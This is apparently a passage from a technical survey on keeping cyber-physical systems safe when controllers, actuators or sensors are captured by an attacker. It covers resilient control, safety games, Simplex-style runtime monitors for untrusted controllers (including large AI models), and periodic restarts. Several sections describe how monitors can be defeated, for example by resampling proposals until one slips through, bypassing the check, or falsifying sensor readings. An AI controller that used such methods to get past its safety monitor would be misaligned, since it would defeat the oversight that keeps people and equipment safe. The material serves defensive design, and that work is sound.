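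It also affects the comparison with robust control, which looks for a single strategy that works without observing the attack. With the canard captured, the robust method could only guarantee bringing the jet within 5.9 units of the target state, even though the jet started 1.7 units away. The resilient controller could reach any target. Some of this difference comes from observing the attack, but the robust calculation also let the attacker use the canard's full range at every moment.

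Bouvier and Ornik prove that, under the energy cap, a driftless system with n state variables needs at least 2n + 1 actuators to survive the loss of any one. Fewer can be enough if each actuator has its own limit instead. For example, a system that moves in two dimensions can survive the loss of any one of four equal thrusters that push both ways along lines 45 degrees apart, whereas it would need at least five actuators under the energy cap.

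A stronger actuator can make a system less resilient. In a larger model of the same jet, with twelve controls, the nozzles that redirect the engine's thrust overpower all the other controls. Removing the nozzles doesn't help, because the rudder then dominates the yaw and no other control can offset it. Restricting the nozzles to 1.4% of their range makes the jet much less agile, but resilient to the loss of any one control, provided that the engine's basic thrust is guaranteed.

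The 2022 paper replaces the energy cap with a separate limit on each control and again finds that the remaining controls can cancel any single control except the thrust nozzles. Because the linear model holds only near steady flight, Bouvier and Ornik calculate which nearby states the jet can reach within 0.2 s of losing an elevon. The jet could recover from a sudden roll of 0.44 radians per second. At 0.5 radians per second, recovery still looked possible on a plot of roll angle against roll rate, but a check of all nine state variables could no longer guarantee it.

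### Staying inside a safe set

Reaching a target doesn't ensure that the system stays safe on the way. In a safety game, the defender wins only if the system never leaves the safe set. *Graph-Based Controller Synthesis for Safety-Constrained, Resilient Systems* (Bucić, Ornik and Topcu, 2018) gives the example of a damaged vehicle on a grid of nine squares. The vehicle can move one square north, south, east or west, or stay put. At each step, the attacker picks one of two groups of moves, and the defender picks a move from that group.

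Suppose the groups are {north, east} and {south, west, stay}. A computer can solve this game by crossing out lost squares:

1. Cross out each square where the attacker can pick a group whose moves all leave the grid. Here that is the north-east corner.
2. Cross out each square where the attacker can pick a group whose moves all lead off the grid or to a crossed-out square.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes. The defender wins from any square that is left.

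In this case the procedure crosses out every square. An attacker who always picks {north, east} forces the vehicle from the centre off the grid within three steps. With the groups {east, west} and {north, south, stay}, the procedure crosses out no squares, because the vehicle can alternate between moving east and west when the attacker picks the first group and stay put otherwise.

The vehicle has the same five moves in both cases, so the defender's chances depend on which actuator controls which moves. Trying every grouping is impractical for larger systems because 30 commands can be divided into four groups in more than 4 × 10¹⁵ ways. Bucić and colleagues instead turn the search into a problem of labelling the edges of a graph, and give an efficient method for finding a safe grouping.

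Without delays, the defender needs to remember only the current square, and the time to solve a game grows in proportion to the number of safe squares. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) notes that under delay, the current observation is not enough to choose a safe move. *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (2023) describes a method that adds a queue of delayed moves to the state, which makes the game exponentially larger. A more practical method solves the game for a short delay, discards the lost positions and then lengthens the delay. This works because a position that is lost with a short delay is also lost with a longer one. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) extends these games from discrete steps to continuous time.

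### An attacker with a fixed budget

Sometimes the defender can't observe the attack and needs a single plan that works against every possible attack. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2015) solve this problem for linear systems and an attacker with an energy budget in *Controller Synthesis for Linear Time-varying Systems with Adversaries*. The plan must avoid all obstacles and reach a goal by a fixed time.

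The program first calculates how far the attacker could push the system from its planned path by each step. Suppose the squares of the attacker's pushes, measured in metres, may add up to at most 1. A single push can shift the craft by at most 1 m, but 25 pushes of 0.2 m each stay within the same limit and shift it by 5 m. The planned path must therefore be at least 5 m from every obstacle after 25 steps. With several state variables, the possible shifts form an ellipsoid. For linear systems, its size doesn't depend on the plan, so the program can calculate it once, add the safety margins and search for a path as if there were no attacker.

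If no path satisfies the enlarged margins, the algorithm proves that no plan exists. Designers can use this to find the largest budget that a system can withstand. The proof covers only plans that the defender fixes in advance. If the craft has 4 m of clearance, no such plan is safe for 25 steps, but a defender who measures and corrects the position at every step keeps the craft from straying more than 1 m. Huang and colleagues extend the algorithm to controllers that depend on the state.

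The main example is a helicopter autopilot with 16 state variables that flies between buildings and trees to a waypoint. The algorithm solved problems of this size in minutes.

### Proofs that a winning strategy exists

Differential game logic extends the logic that KeYmaera X uses for hybrid programs. In an ordinary box formula, the proof has to cover every choice in the program. Game logic adds an operator, written as a raised d, that hands the choices inside it to the other player. The craft under attack becomes

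```
x = 0 → [( w := * ; ?(−0.5 ≤ w ≤ 0.5) ;
           (u := * ; ?(−1 ≤ u ≤ 1))ᵈ ;
           t := 0 ;
           { x′ = u + w,  t′ = 1  &  t ≤ 0.1 }
         )*] x = 0
```

The box now means that the defender has a strategy that keeps x at 0, however the attacker plays. The formula is true, because the defender can answer each w with u = −w. If we swap the first two lines inside the loop, the defender has to choose u before knowing w, and the formula becomes false.

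This model holds both thrusts constant for up to 0.1 s. *Differential Hybrid Games* (2015) lets the players change their inputs during the motion. It also proves that the two players can't both have winning strategies for opposite goals from the same state.

According to *Differential Game Logic* (2014), a proof certifies that a winning strategy exists, but an engineer also needs the strategy itself. In constructive game logic, every proof yields a strategy. *Refining Constructive Hybrid Games* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2020) proves that such a strategy can be turned into an ordinary hybrid system with the same property.

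*Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2021) introduces Kaisar, a language and proof checker for this logic. The user writes the defender's strategy as a program and adds facts that should hold at particular points. Kaisar checks those facts and checks that the program follows the rules of the game. A proof can cover both safety and progress, for example that a vehicle reaches its destination without a collision.

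Bohrer and Platzer's case studies reproduce and extend earlier proofs about driving in one and two dimensions. The adversary can disturb, within limits, both the vehicle's motion and the timing of the controller's decisions. The studies show that people can write and check such proofs for small vehicle models. They provide less evidence about the effort involved, which Bohrer and Platzer measured mainly by counting lines of proof, a measure they call incomplete. A person must still supply the key ideas for proofs about larger models.

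### Many dimensions and nonlinear motion

The grid method becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. With 100 values per variable, a system with three variables has a million states and one with six has a trillion. The helicopter's 16 variables would give 10³² states. Solving the continuous game exactly requires solving Isaacs's equation, which Bouvier and Ornik describe as intractable. The faster methods avoid this equation, mostly by assuming linear dynamics.

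Many robots aren't linear. The effect of an arm's shoulder motor, for example, depends on how far the elbow is bent, so the remaining motors may overcome it in one posture and fail in another. Hájek's theorem doesn't apply directly to such systems because its proof relies on linearity. Bouvier, Panag and colleagues extend one direction of the theorem to a broad class of nonlinear systems. They show that a system is resilient if the defender can reach every target with the thrust left after cancelling the worst attack. The converse is an open question, so a system that fails this test may still be resilient.

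*Finite-time Reachability for Constrained, Partially Uncontrolled Nonlinear Systems* (Padmanabhan and Ornik, 2026) gives a method for nonlinear systems that doesn't require observing the captured input. It divides the available time into intervals, each half as long as the one before. At the start of each interval, the controller measures the state and chooses a constant command that would reach the target by the end of the interval if a simplified model were exact. The error shrinks towards zero because it has less time to build up in each interval.

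The guarantee requires a stronger trusted thruster than resilience does. The craft can end an interval of length Δ at a distance of cΔ from the target, where c is the captured thruster's strength. Covering that distance in Δ/2 takes a speed of 2c, so the trusted thruster must be at least twice as strong as the captured one. A craft with a trusted thruster of strength 1 and a captured one of strength 0.8 is resilient, but this schedule could require more thrust than the craft has.

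Padmanabhan and Ornik simulated the fighter jet with a captured canard and nonlinear wind. The jet came to rest at the planned 20 s, and the calculation took less than half a second on a laptop. They warn that real systems may not meet the theorem's conditions, and their own example doesn't. The theorem requires one constant to be below 2, but it is above 8 when calculated from the published figures. So although the simulated jet withstood one attack signal, the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would withstand another.

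## Putting a trusted check between an untrusted controller and the actuators

An attacker who has captured only the controller's software can affect the plant only through the commands that the software sends. Engineers can therefore place a small trusted program in front of the actuators that passes on safe commands and replaces the others. This design is called runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues introduced in 1998 for upgrading the software of running control systems. It has four parts:

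- an untrusted controller, which does the everyday driving and may be a neural network or a captured program
- a monitor, which reads the state of the plant at every decision
- a fallback, which is a simple controller that someone has proved safe
- a switching rule, which tells the monitor when to use the fallback's command instead of the untrusted one.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large AI models, because the models are so difficult to verify formally.

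The switching rule has to check whether the fallback could still keep the plant safe after the untrusted command has run. Checking only that the next state is safe isn't enough. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) points out that a moving machine has inertia, so by then it may be too late to act. With the car moving at 20 m/s, a monitor that only required it to be clear of the obstacle 0.1 s from now would allow acceleration until the obstacle was 2.01 m away. The condition ψ, which takes full braking as the fallback, allows acceleration at that speed only if the obstacle is more than 42.81 m away.

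### Why the car's proof covers a hostile controller

The car's original proof holds whichever command the controller picks when ψ allows both, so it still holds if an attacker makes the choice. At every decision, the attacker can pick any command the 42.81 m check allows, and the car still stops in time.

That model has only two commands, while an attacker might send 1.3 m/s² or −0.4 m/s². To cover these, let u be the proposed command (¬ means "not"):

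```
u := * ; ?(−B ≤ u ≤ A) ;
( (?ψ ; a := u)  ∪  (?¬ψ ; a := −B) ) ;
```

The first line lets the untrusted software propose anything within the actuators' limits. The second passes the proposal on if ψ holds and brakes if it doesn't. The model discards any run in which a proposal is outside the limits, but a real attacker can still send one, so a real monitor also has to replace such proposals.

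The earlier algebra works with u in place of A. After s seconds at u, the car can still stop if

2Bd > v² + (u + B)(us² + 2vs).

While the car moves forwards, the right-hand side grows with u, so full acceleration is the worst case, and ψ already allows for it.

The same inequality, with s = ε, gives a less restrictive rule. Instead of braking fully whenever ψ fails, the monitor can admit every command that satisfies the inequality. At 20 m/s, these are:

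| Distance to the obstacle | Admitted commands (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| 43 m | −5 to 2 |
| 42.4 m | −5 to about 0.98 |
| 42 m | −5 to just below 0 |
| 41 m | −5 to about −2.5 |

At 42 m, for example, coasting for 0.1 s would use up 2 m and leave exactly the 40 m the car needs to stop.

Captured software can still brake needlessly or keep the car from ever arriving, because the proof only rules out hitting the obstacle ahead.

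### What the check depends on

The untrusted software must be able to reach the brakes and motor only through the check. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) call this the no-bypass rule in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. The rogue program in a robot's middleware that Feng and colleagues describe violates this rule. So does a shortcut that skips the check when the untrusted software reports high confidence, since compromised software can always report high confidence. If the monitor shares a computer with the software it checks, it must also be isolated from that software.

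The fallback has to work from every state in which the monitor might switch to it. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, distinguishes the safe set from the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can keep the plant safe, and describes confusing the two as a common error. The car's safe set is d > 0, but its recoverable set is 2Bd > v². A fallback can also be too weak. In Al-Eryani's simulation of a mobile-phone network, the fallback had to keep cells from overloading while an attacker's devices added genuine traffic. It succeeded with two extra sessions per period but failed with five, even though the monitor had correct readings and switched when it should.

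An attacker who has captured the software may be able to weaken the fallback before it is needed, for example by making the car accelerate and brake repeatedly until the brakes overheat. The car's model has no variable for brake temperature, so the proof would remain valid even though B had dropped.

The check must also finish in time, because a late decision can cause a crash, as in the example of the overloaded processor. The monitor therefore needs a time limit on its calculation and a safe command to send when the limit expires.

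### Checking a whole plan instead of proving the fallback

Some fallbacks are themselves hard to verify, for example if they use a neural network. Mehmood and colleagues' Black-Box Simplex architecture trusts neither the main controller nor the fallback. At each step:

1. The main controller proposes one command.
2. A backup planner adds further commands that should bring the system to safety.
3. The monitor simulates the complete plan and accepts it only if the system would stay safe forever, with the plan's last command repeated indefinitely.
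4. An accepted plan replaces the one in the monitor's memory. Otherwise, the monitor keeps the old plan.
5. The monitor sends the first command of the stored plan to the actuators and deletes it from the plan, unless it is the only one left.

Suppose the car is moving at 20 m/s and is 42.90 m from the obstacle. The plan "accelerate once, then brake" stops the car just in time, so the monitor accepts the plan. After 0.1 s, the attacker proposes accelerating again. Every plan that starts this way ends in a collision, so the monitor rejects the proposal and sends the next command in its stored plan, which is to brake.

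Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the main controller and the planner produce, provided that the monitor's stored plan is safe at the start and the monitor replaces it only with other safe plans. The proof is a short induction, which works because what remains of a safe plan after its first command is still safe. If a check takes too long, the monitor abandons it and follows the stored plan. The paper is about faulty controllers, but the theorem also covers hostile ones because it puts no limits on their outputs. The monitor's code, memory and readings must still be trustworthy.

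In one simulation, F-16 fighter jets flew towards each other from the edge of a circle 90,000 feet across. The backup planner used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for drones. When three aircraft relied on the networks alone, two came within 175 feet of each other. With the monitor, which required a separation of at least 1,500 feet, the three stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. With the monitor and 15 aircraft, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet.

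The monitor might be too slow for live use with so many aircraft. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. Decisions are 2 s apart, so a single processor could simulate only about 7 s of flight for all 15 aircraft before the next one. Crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Without more processors, the check would often time out and leave the aircraft on their stored plans. These plans are safe, but the first has every aircraft fly in circles.

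In another simulation, 12 robots crossed a smaller circle, and the monitor had to keep them at least 1.7 units apart. The smallest distance was 1.724 units. However, the model advances in steps of 0.3 s, and two robots at top speed can move 1.2 units relative to each other in one step. They could come as close as 1.59 units between steps without the monitor rejecting the plan. The car's proof doesn't have this gap because it covers every instant.

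### Enforcing rules on industrial controllers

The programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that run water plants and factories repeat a scan cycle in which they read the sensors, run the program and send the commands. Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, give each PLC a trusted proxy through which all its readings, commands and messages to other PLCs pass. The proxy has no Internet or USB connection, and nobody can reprogram it while it runs.

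The proxy enforces a rule about the order of events rather than simulating the plant. For example, the rule might be "once the tank is full, the pumps stay off for the next m cycles". The proxy suppresses any command that breaks the rule. If the PLC ends its cycle without sending a command that the rule requires, the proxy inserts one. An algorithm builds the proxy from the rule.

Lanotte and colleagues argue that trusting the proxy instead of the PLC is an improvement because the proxy has a much smaller job. The PLC still runs the process, communicates with the outside world and receives all software updates, while the proxy's rule follows from the physics of the plant and rarely needs to change.

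The proxy is proven sound, meaning that the commands leaving it follow the rule whatever a compromised PLC does, and transparent, meaning that it never interferes with a PLC that already follows the rule. Neither property guarantees that the rule is strong enough to protect the plant, and the first test exposed a rule that was too weak.

The test used a simulated water plant with three tanks, a simplified version of the SWaT testbed. Malware in the first PLC stopped closing the valve that leads to tank 2. The proxy's rule covered only the pumps that fill tank 1, so the proxy did not correct the valve, and tank 2 overflowed. Lanotte and colleagues then added a rule that the first PLC must close the valve in the same cycle that the second PLC requests it, which prevented the overflow.

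Another attack subtracted 30 from the tank 2 level reading inside the second PLC, so the PLC never sent its request. A rule on that PLC's proxy fixed this, because the proxy still received the true level and could insert the missing request.

Malware can also wear out a valve by opening and closing it rapidly, so another rule forbids doing both within 10 s. This rule contradicts the one that requires closing the valve on request if the second PLC sends a close request 2 s after the valve opened. The paper tests the two rules against different attacks. An engineer who wants to enforce both rules would have to adjust them so that some action is always permitted.

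The proxies ran on configurable chips at 1 MHz, at least 1,000 times the rate of the PLCs' scan cycles, so they caused almost no delay. The work doesn't cover attacks on the sensors or on the wires that lead to the proxy. The proxy would use a false level reading from either source, just as the PLC would.

### Why the monitor should certify a set of commands

Planners based on neural networks or language models often produce many proposals and use the first one that passes the check. In September 2026, Wan and colleagues showed that this practice can defeat a check that makes few errors on any single proposal.

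Suppose every proposal is unsafe, and the check wrongly admits each one with a probability of 5%. In the paper's example, the mistakes are independent because the safety of each proposal depends on a different quantity, which the monitor measures with a separate random error. The check rejects ten proposals in a row with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so an unsafe command gets through about 40% of the time. With 50 proposals, that probability falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, and an unsafe command gets through about 92% of the time.

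Even a planner that isn't malicious can cause this by retrying. The size of the effect depends on how the check's errors are related. If the check is wrong about either all the proposals or none, the risk stays at 5%. If it is never wrong about more than one of them, the risk rises to 50% after ten tries and 100% after 20.

The monitor should compute the set of permitted commands before it considers any proposal. The relevant error is then the probability that this set contains any unsafe command. If it contains none, the attacker cannot get an unsafe command approved, no matter how many it proposes.

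Wan and colleagues prove that for the worst possible source of proposals, the probability of carrying out an unsafe command equals the probability that the set contains one. The probability can't be higher because the actuators only receive commands from the set, and an attacker who knows the true state and the set can reach it by picking an unsafe command whenever there is one.

A command is "unsafe" here if the fallback is not guaranteed to be able to protect the system after the command is carried out. Such a command may turn out to be harmless, so a system might avoid accidents even if the whole set is not certified. But certifying the whole set is necessary to bound the risk of unsafe commands from an arbitrary source.

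For the car, the set follows from the inequality above. Suppose the monitor's sensors show only that the obstacle is between 42.9 and 43.3 m away and that the speed is between 19.9 and 20.1 m/s. A command belongs in the set if it is safe for every combination of these values, and the worst combination is 42.9 m and 20.1 m/s. The set then runs from −5 to about 1.2 m/s². If the sensors showed that the values were exactly 42.9 m and 20 m/s, the monitor could allow the full 2 m/s². Better sensors therefore let the untrusted controller use a wider range of commands with the same safety guarantee.

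For a run of T decisions, the theorem gives

probability of harm ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η,

where αₜ is the largest possible probability, given any earlier events, that the set at decision t contains an unsafe command, and η is the probability that the guarantee for the fallback fails. The car makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so even an α of one in a million adds up to 3.6% per hour.

A second version of the bound does not grow with the number of decisions in the run. This version holds if the monitor's range of possible states contains the true state throughout the run, except with probability Γ, and the monitor calculates the set from that range by a fixed procedure with no random sampling. The risk for the whole run is then at most Γ + η.

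Both versions assume the no-bypass rule and a fallback proved in advance. The probabilities must also hold for every source of proposals, including one that has access to the true state and adapts to it. An error rate measured while an ordinary planner was driving doesn't satisfy this condition. When these assumptions hold, engineers can retrain or replace the untrusted controller without redoing the safety argument.

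### When the attacker also falsifies the monitor's readings

Random measurement errors have a known probability, but an attacker can choose the errors. Suppose the car has two distance sensors and the attacker controls one of them. At 20 m/s, sensor 1 reads 60 m and sensor 2 reads 42 m. Either of these situations would produce those readings:

- The obstacle is 60 m away, and the attacker has falsified sensor 2. The car may accelerate.
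- The obstacle is 42 m away, and the attacker has falsified sensor 1. The car must start braking now.

Waiting doesn't help the monitor, because both distances shrink at the same rate. The attacker can keep the readings 18 m apart, and speed sensors would report the same speed in both cases. The monitor lets the car crash in one case if it allows acceleration, and stops the car needlessly in the other if it brakes. More computing power wouldn't help, because the input is identical in both cases.

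Wan and colleagues quantify the dilemma with a second theorem. Let α be the probability of wrongly allowing acceleration at 42 m and β the probability of wrongly refusing it at 60 m. Let δ measure how different the readings are in the two situations, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. Then α + β + δ ≥ 1. If the readings are identical, a monitor that allows acceleration at most 1% of the time at 42 m, where it is dangerous, must refuse it at least 99% of the time at 60 m, where it is safe.

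A third distance sensor resolves the ambiguity if at most one of the three is false, as with the three speed sensors. The general condition uses sparse observability. A system is observable if its sensor readings over time, together with the commands sent, determine its state. It is k-sparse observable if it remains observable after removing any k sensors.

The sensors can measure different things. A car with three distance sensors and no speedometer is 2-sparse observable, since any one sensor gives the distance and its successive readings give the speed. A car with one distance sensor and three speed sensors isn't 1-sparse observable, because speed readings alone don't give the distance to the obstacle.

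When an attacker falsifies s sensors and there is no noise, the readings determine the full state if and only if the system is 2s-sparse observable. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) builds on this known result. The two-sensor car shows why the number doubles. The attacker falsifies only one sensor, but the two possible states disagree on both, and the monitor can't tell which sensor's reading is false.

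A monitor only has to determine which side of the safety boundary the plant is on, not the plant's full state. Al-Eryani proves that with q falsified sensor channels and no noise, a monitor can guarantee safety if and only if the safety-relevant quantity can still be determined after any 2q channels are removed. The theorem covers linear systems and a monitor that lets the untrusted controller continue until the plant actually leaves a specified region. It also assumes that the monitor switches without delay, that the attacker keeps to the same channels, and that the untrusted controller can push the plant in the direction the remaining sensors can't detect. If the controller can't do this, the plant may be unable to reach the dangerous state, so a system that fails the condition may still be safe.

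Tan and colleagues had already proved a result with a similar sensor condition in 2024. They showed that a safe controller exists if the sensors left after removing any 2s of them determine the safety-relevant quantity now and in the future, and some further requirements hold. For linear systems, this sensor condition is the same as Al-Eryani's, because a direction that the sensors can't detect stays undetectable as the system evolves. Al-Eryani's contribution is to apply the condition to the switching rule of a runtime monitor and to prove that such a monitor needs it.

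### Trusted sensors and forced stops

Al-Eryani tested the condition on a simulated radio network, not on a robot or a vehicle. The network has six mobile-phone cells in a ring, and each cell passes some of its load to its neighbours. An attacker can falsify the six measurements that come from customers' phones, while two other measurements come from trusted counters inside the base stations. The results support the general mechanism, but the numbers apply only to this network.

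The monitor can tolerate one falsified channel if an overload in any cell counts as unsafe, two if only one particular cell matters, and three if only the total load matters. Narrowing the safety condition doesn't always help, since the limit is still one when three alternating cells matter.

Trusted sensors make a larger difference. With three counters, the monitor tolerates any two falsified channels. If the attacker can't reach the counters, it tolerates falsification of all six phone measurements, because the three counters determine the state of the network by themselves and the monitor can ignore the phones. Two counters don't determine the state by themselves, and the limit stays at one falsified channel even when they are trusted. In a noise-free model of the car, a single trusted distance sensor is enough.

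These limits can come out too high when engineers calculate them from an estimated model. When Al-Eryani fitted the network's equations to recorded data, with an error of about 0.14%, the standard test gave a limit of three falsified channels instead of one. In the exact model, the symmetry of the ring hides some states completely. The small errors broke that symmetry, so those states seemed detectable in the fitted model, though their signal was far too faint to measure in practice. Al-Eryani therefore recommends requiring a minimum signal strength. With a suitable minimum, the fitted model gave the correct answer.

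A monitor that doesn't meet the condition can still protect the plant by assuming the worst state consistent with the readings. In the car with two sensors, it would assume 42 m and brake. In Al-Eryani's simulation, a monitor that accepted whichever consistent state the attacker preferred let the load climb to 52.9 times the overload limit without switching to the fallback. A monitor that assumed the worst state kept the load below 0.6 times the limit.

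The attacker can then trigger the fallback at will, for example by reporting an obstacle 5 m ahead. An attack that would have caused a crash now causes a loss of service. This is usually better for a car, but may not be for a hospital's power supply.

The worst-case monitor must also allow for the age of its information. It uses a series of past readings to work out the plant's state at the start of that series. A version that didn't project this state forward to the present let the load reach 18.5 times the limit. If the car's estimate were 0.5 s old, the car could already be 10 m closer to the obstacle.

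### When no command is admissible

Assuming the worst case works for the car because braking is safe at every distance. In a water tank that drains constantly, however, one level sensor may read almost full and the other almost empty. Opening the inlet overflows the tank if the first sensor is correct, and closing it lets the tank run dry if the second is correct. If either could happen before the next decision, no command is safe in both cases.

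This is a central difficulty for safety filters, which change the untrusted command as little as possible to satisfy a safety condition. Let h be a measure of safety that is negative in unsafe states. A common condition is

h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now),

with γ between 0 and 1, so the margin can shrink by at most a fixed fraction per step. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, built a filter for drones that imposes this condition for every state consistent with the readings, allowing for noise and a limited number of falsified sensors. They tried it in simulation and on a real drone that had to stay inside a virtual fence.

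Their theorem guarantees safety only if the filter can always find a command. They note that this is hard to verify in general, and that under some attacks every possible command carries a risk. When the filter found no command, the drone switched to a target velocity of zero, which they call safe but conservative. In their model the drone follows velocity commands with a lag τ, so at speed v it drifts another vτ metres before it stops (2 m at 4 m/s with a lag of 0.5 s). The fallback is therefore safe only if every position the drone might be in is more than vτ metres from the fence.

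Redundant sensors remove part of the problem. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) proves that the filter always has a command if the system is 2s-sparse observable, because the readings then leave only one possible state. If the system is only s-sparse observable, the existence of a command is generally difficult to establish in advance.

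Even with perfect sensors, a badly chosen h can leave the filter with no available command that satisfies its condition. Suppose the car's filter uses the distance itself, h = d, with γ = 0.1. At 20 m/s, it allows full acceleration until the obstacle is 20.1 m away. One step later, the car is 18.09 m away at 20.2 m/s, and satisfying the condition would take braking of about 42 m/s², but the brakes deliver only 5 m/s². The car was already unable to stop in time at 20.1 m, since it needs 40 m, but the filter did not brake earlier because this h ignores speed.

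Setting h = 2Bd − v², the stopping margin from the original proof, removes this difficulty. Full braking leaves the margin unchanged, so while the margin is positive and the brakes work as modelled, the filter always has at least one command it can send.

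## Recovering a fully captured controller before the plant becomes unsafe

A trusted monitor can't protect the plant if an attacker captures the monitor as well, which can happen when it runs on the same computer as the untrusted software. The plant then stays safe only if something removes the attacker before the plant can reach a dangerous state. A vehicle's motion, a water level and a room's temperature all take time to change, so designers can calculate how soon the plant could become unsafe.

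### How long a capture may last

As calculated earlier, a car that an attacker accelerates for t seconds from 20 m/s covers 40 + 28t + 1.4t² metres before it can stop. If the obstacle is 60 m away, the longest capture the car can survive therefore satisfies

60 = 40 + 28t + 1.4t²,

which gives t ≈ 0.69 s. This safe capture time depends heavily on the distance:

| Distance at 20 m/s | Safe capture time |
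|---|---|
| 45 m | 0.18 s |
| 60 m | 0.69 s |
| 80 m | 1.34 s |
| 100 m | 1.95 s |

Detecting the attack, restarting the controller and applying the brakes must all fit within this time. If the restart takes 0.39 s and the brakes need 0.1 s to take hold, the car at 60 m has 0.2 s left for detection.

These figures assume that the motor keeps following its last command during the restart. If the motor's electronics cut the power whenever the controller sends no commands, the car coasts instead. With a 0.39 s restart and brakes that act instantly, the attacker can hold the controller for 0.41 s before the restart begins, compared with 0.30 s if the car keeps accelerating. But the designer then has to trust those electronics.

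### A restart that the attacker can't prevent

An attacker with full control of the computer can switch off any attack detector that runs on it. Abdi Taghi Abad (2019), in *Safety and Security of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Illinois, describes a design that doesn't need one. It repeats five steps:

1. A separate hardware timer sends a signal to the computer's restart pin.
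2. The computer restarts and loads a clean copy of its software from read-only memory. Its network and other external connections stay off.
3. A safe controller steers the plant away from danger. Meanwhile, another program calculates the safe capture time from the plant's current state.
4. The computer subtracts the restart time from the result and sets the timer. The timer accepts only one setting after each restart and ignores all others until it has fired.
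5. The computer turns its connections on and starts the ordinary controller, which an attacker may capture immediately.

Steps 3 and 4 are trustworthy because the software is fresh and cannot be reached from outside. At 60 m, the car's timer would fire after 0.30 s. Even if the attacker captures the controller immediately and the car also accelerates throughout the restart, the safe controller takes over after 0.69 s, just in time to brake. Below about 51 m, the safe capture time is shorter than the restart, so the safe controller stays in charge and keeps braking.

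To find the safe capture time, the program tries different lengths of time. For each, it calculates every state the plant could reach under any commands its actuators accept. A length is acceptable only if none of these states is unsafe and the safe controller can recover the plant from every state possible at the end of that time. The calculation overestimates the set of reachable states, so its errors lead to earlier restarts rather than accidents.

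### A helicopter and a warehouse

Abdi Taghi Abad tested the design on a laboratory helicopter fixed to a stand and on a simulated warehouse whose temperature had to stay between 20 and 30 degrees. Both used the same type of controller board, which took up to 390 ms to restart. The timer was a separate low-cost microcontroller.

The dissertation also tests a version that keeps the safe controller in a part of the processor isolated from the attacker. Switching to that part takes less than 12 microseconds, so this version doesn't need a restart every time.

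| | Helicopter | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Longest safe capture time | 1.23 s | 6,235 s |
| Time left for the ordinary controller, with restarts | 51.2% | 99.9% |
| Time left for the ordinary controller, with isolation | 85.1% | 99.9% |

Each percentage is an average over the states in which that version can let the ordinary controller run. Isolation made this set 234% larger for the helicopter. It made no noticeable difference for the warehouse, because a 390 ms restart is negligible when the attacker may need more than an hour and a half to cause harm.

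In the warehouse test, malicious software ran both heaters at full power while it was 45 degrees outside. The computer restarted before the room reached 30 degrees. On the helicopter, the attacks disabled the ordinary controller, fed it false readings or switched off the motors. The helicopter never hit the surface below it. But when the motor attack resumed after every restart, the helicopter spent most of its time restarting or recovering and made no progress along its route.

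### Restarting on a fixed schedule

Software rejuvenation means restarting a program from a clean state at intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Huang and colleagues introduced it in 1995 for programs that become less reliable the longer they run. *Software Rejuvenation for Secure Tracking Control* (2018) explains that when rejuvenation is used as a defence against attacks, the interval has to depend on how long the plant can survive an attack, rather than on how often the software fails by itself. The paper's method also authenticates the target positions that a vehicle receives over a network that may be compromised.

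Romagnoli, Krogh and Sinopoli (2018), in *Design of Software Rejuvenation for CPS Security Using Invariant Sets*, calculate the schedule before the system runs. They define an inner set of states well inside the safe set and prove that the plant stays safe forever under three conditions:

- The plant starts in the safe set.
- From any safe state, the safe controller can bring the plant into the inner set within a bounded time.
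- From the inner set, no permitted commands can take the plant out of the safe set before the next refresh is complete.

After each refresh, the computer checks whether the plant is in the inner set. If it is, the ordinary controller resumes immediately. Otherwise, the safe controller first brings the plant back into the inner set.

With a smaller inner set, the attacker must push the plant farther to make it unsafe, but the safe controller also takes longer to return the plant to that set. In the example of a hovering quadcopter, the inner set is a tenth as wide as the safe set. The quadcopter can withstand 0.37 s of hostile control. The refresh takes 0.1 s of that, so the ordinary controller can run for 0.27 s at a time.

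Even this short interval requires trusted hardware to restrict the turning forces to about a fifteenth of their normal limit for roll and pitch and a hundredth for yaw. The ordinary controller has to fly under these restrictions, while the safe controller can use the full range. Romagnoli and colleagues calculated the 0.37 s from a linear model that is accurate only near steady hovering. The drone stayed within its safety limits in several simulations with a nonlinear model, including one in which the attacker switched off all four propellers, but the proof doesn't cover that model.

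### When the next attack comes too soon

Repeated captures can cause a crash even if the car could stop in time after each one alone, so the time between them matters. Suppose the attacker captures the car at 60 m and 20 m/s for 0.5 s. The car could still stop with 5.65 m to spare, but it would crash if another 0.5 s capture followed immediately. If the brakes work for 2.7 s between the captures, the car slows to 7.5 m/s before the second one and can still stop afterward, with 5 cm to spare.

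This car can't reverse, so braking doesn't restore the distance it has lost. The car therefore fails the condition that the safe controller can always return the plant to the inner set, and no fixed schedule protects it against endless captures. The design with the adjustable timer can still protect the car, because its safe controller keeps the car stopped once the safe capture time is too short.

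For plants that can regain their margin, Niu, Al Maruf and colleagues (2022), in *An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee*, calculate how far apart successful attacks must be. An attack cycle runs from one successful intrusion to the next. If the controller updates every δ seconds and needs at most N updates to recover, each capture lasts at most Nδ. If the plant then needs up to τ seconds to regain its margin, each attack cycle must last at least

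τ + Nδ.

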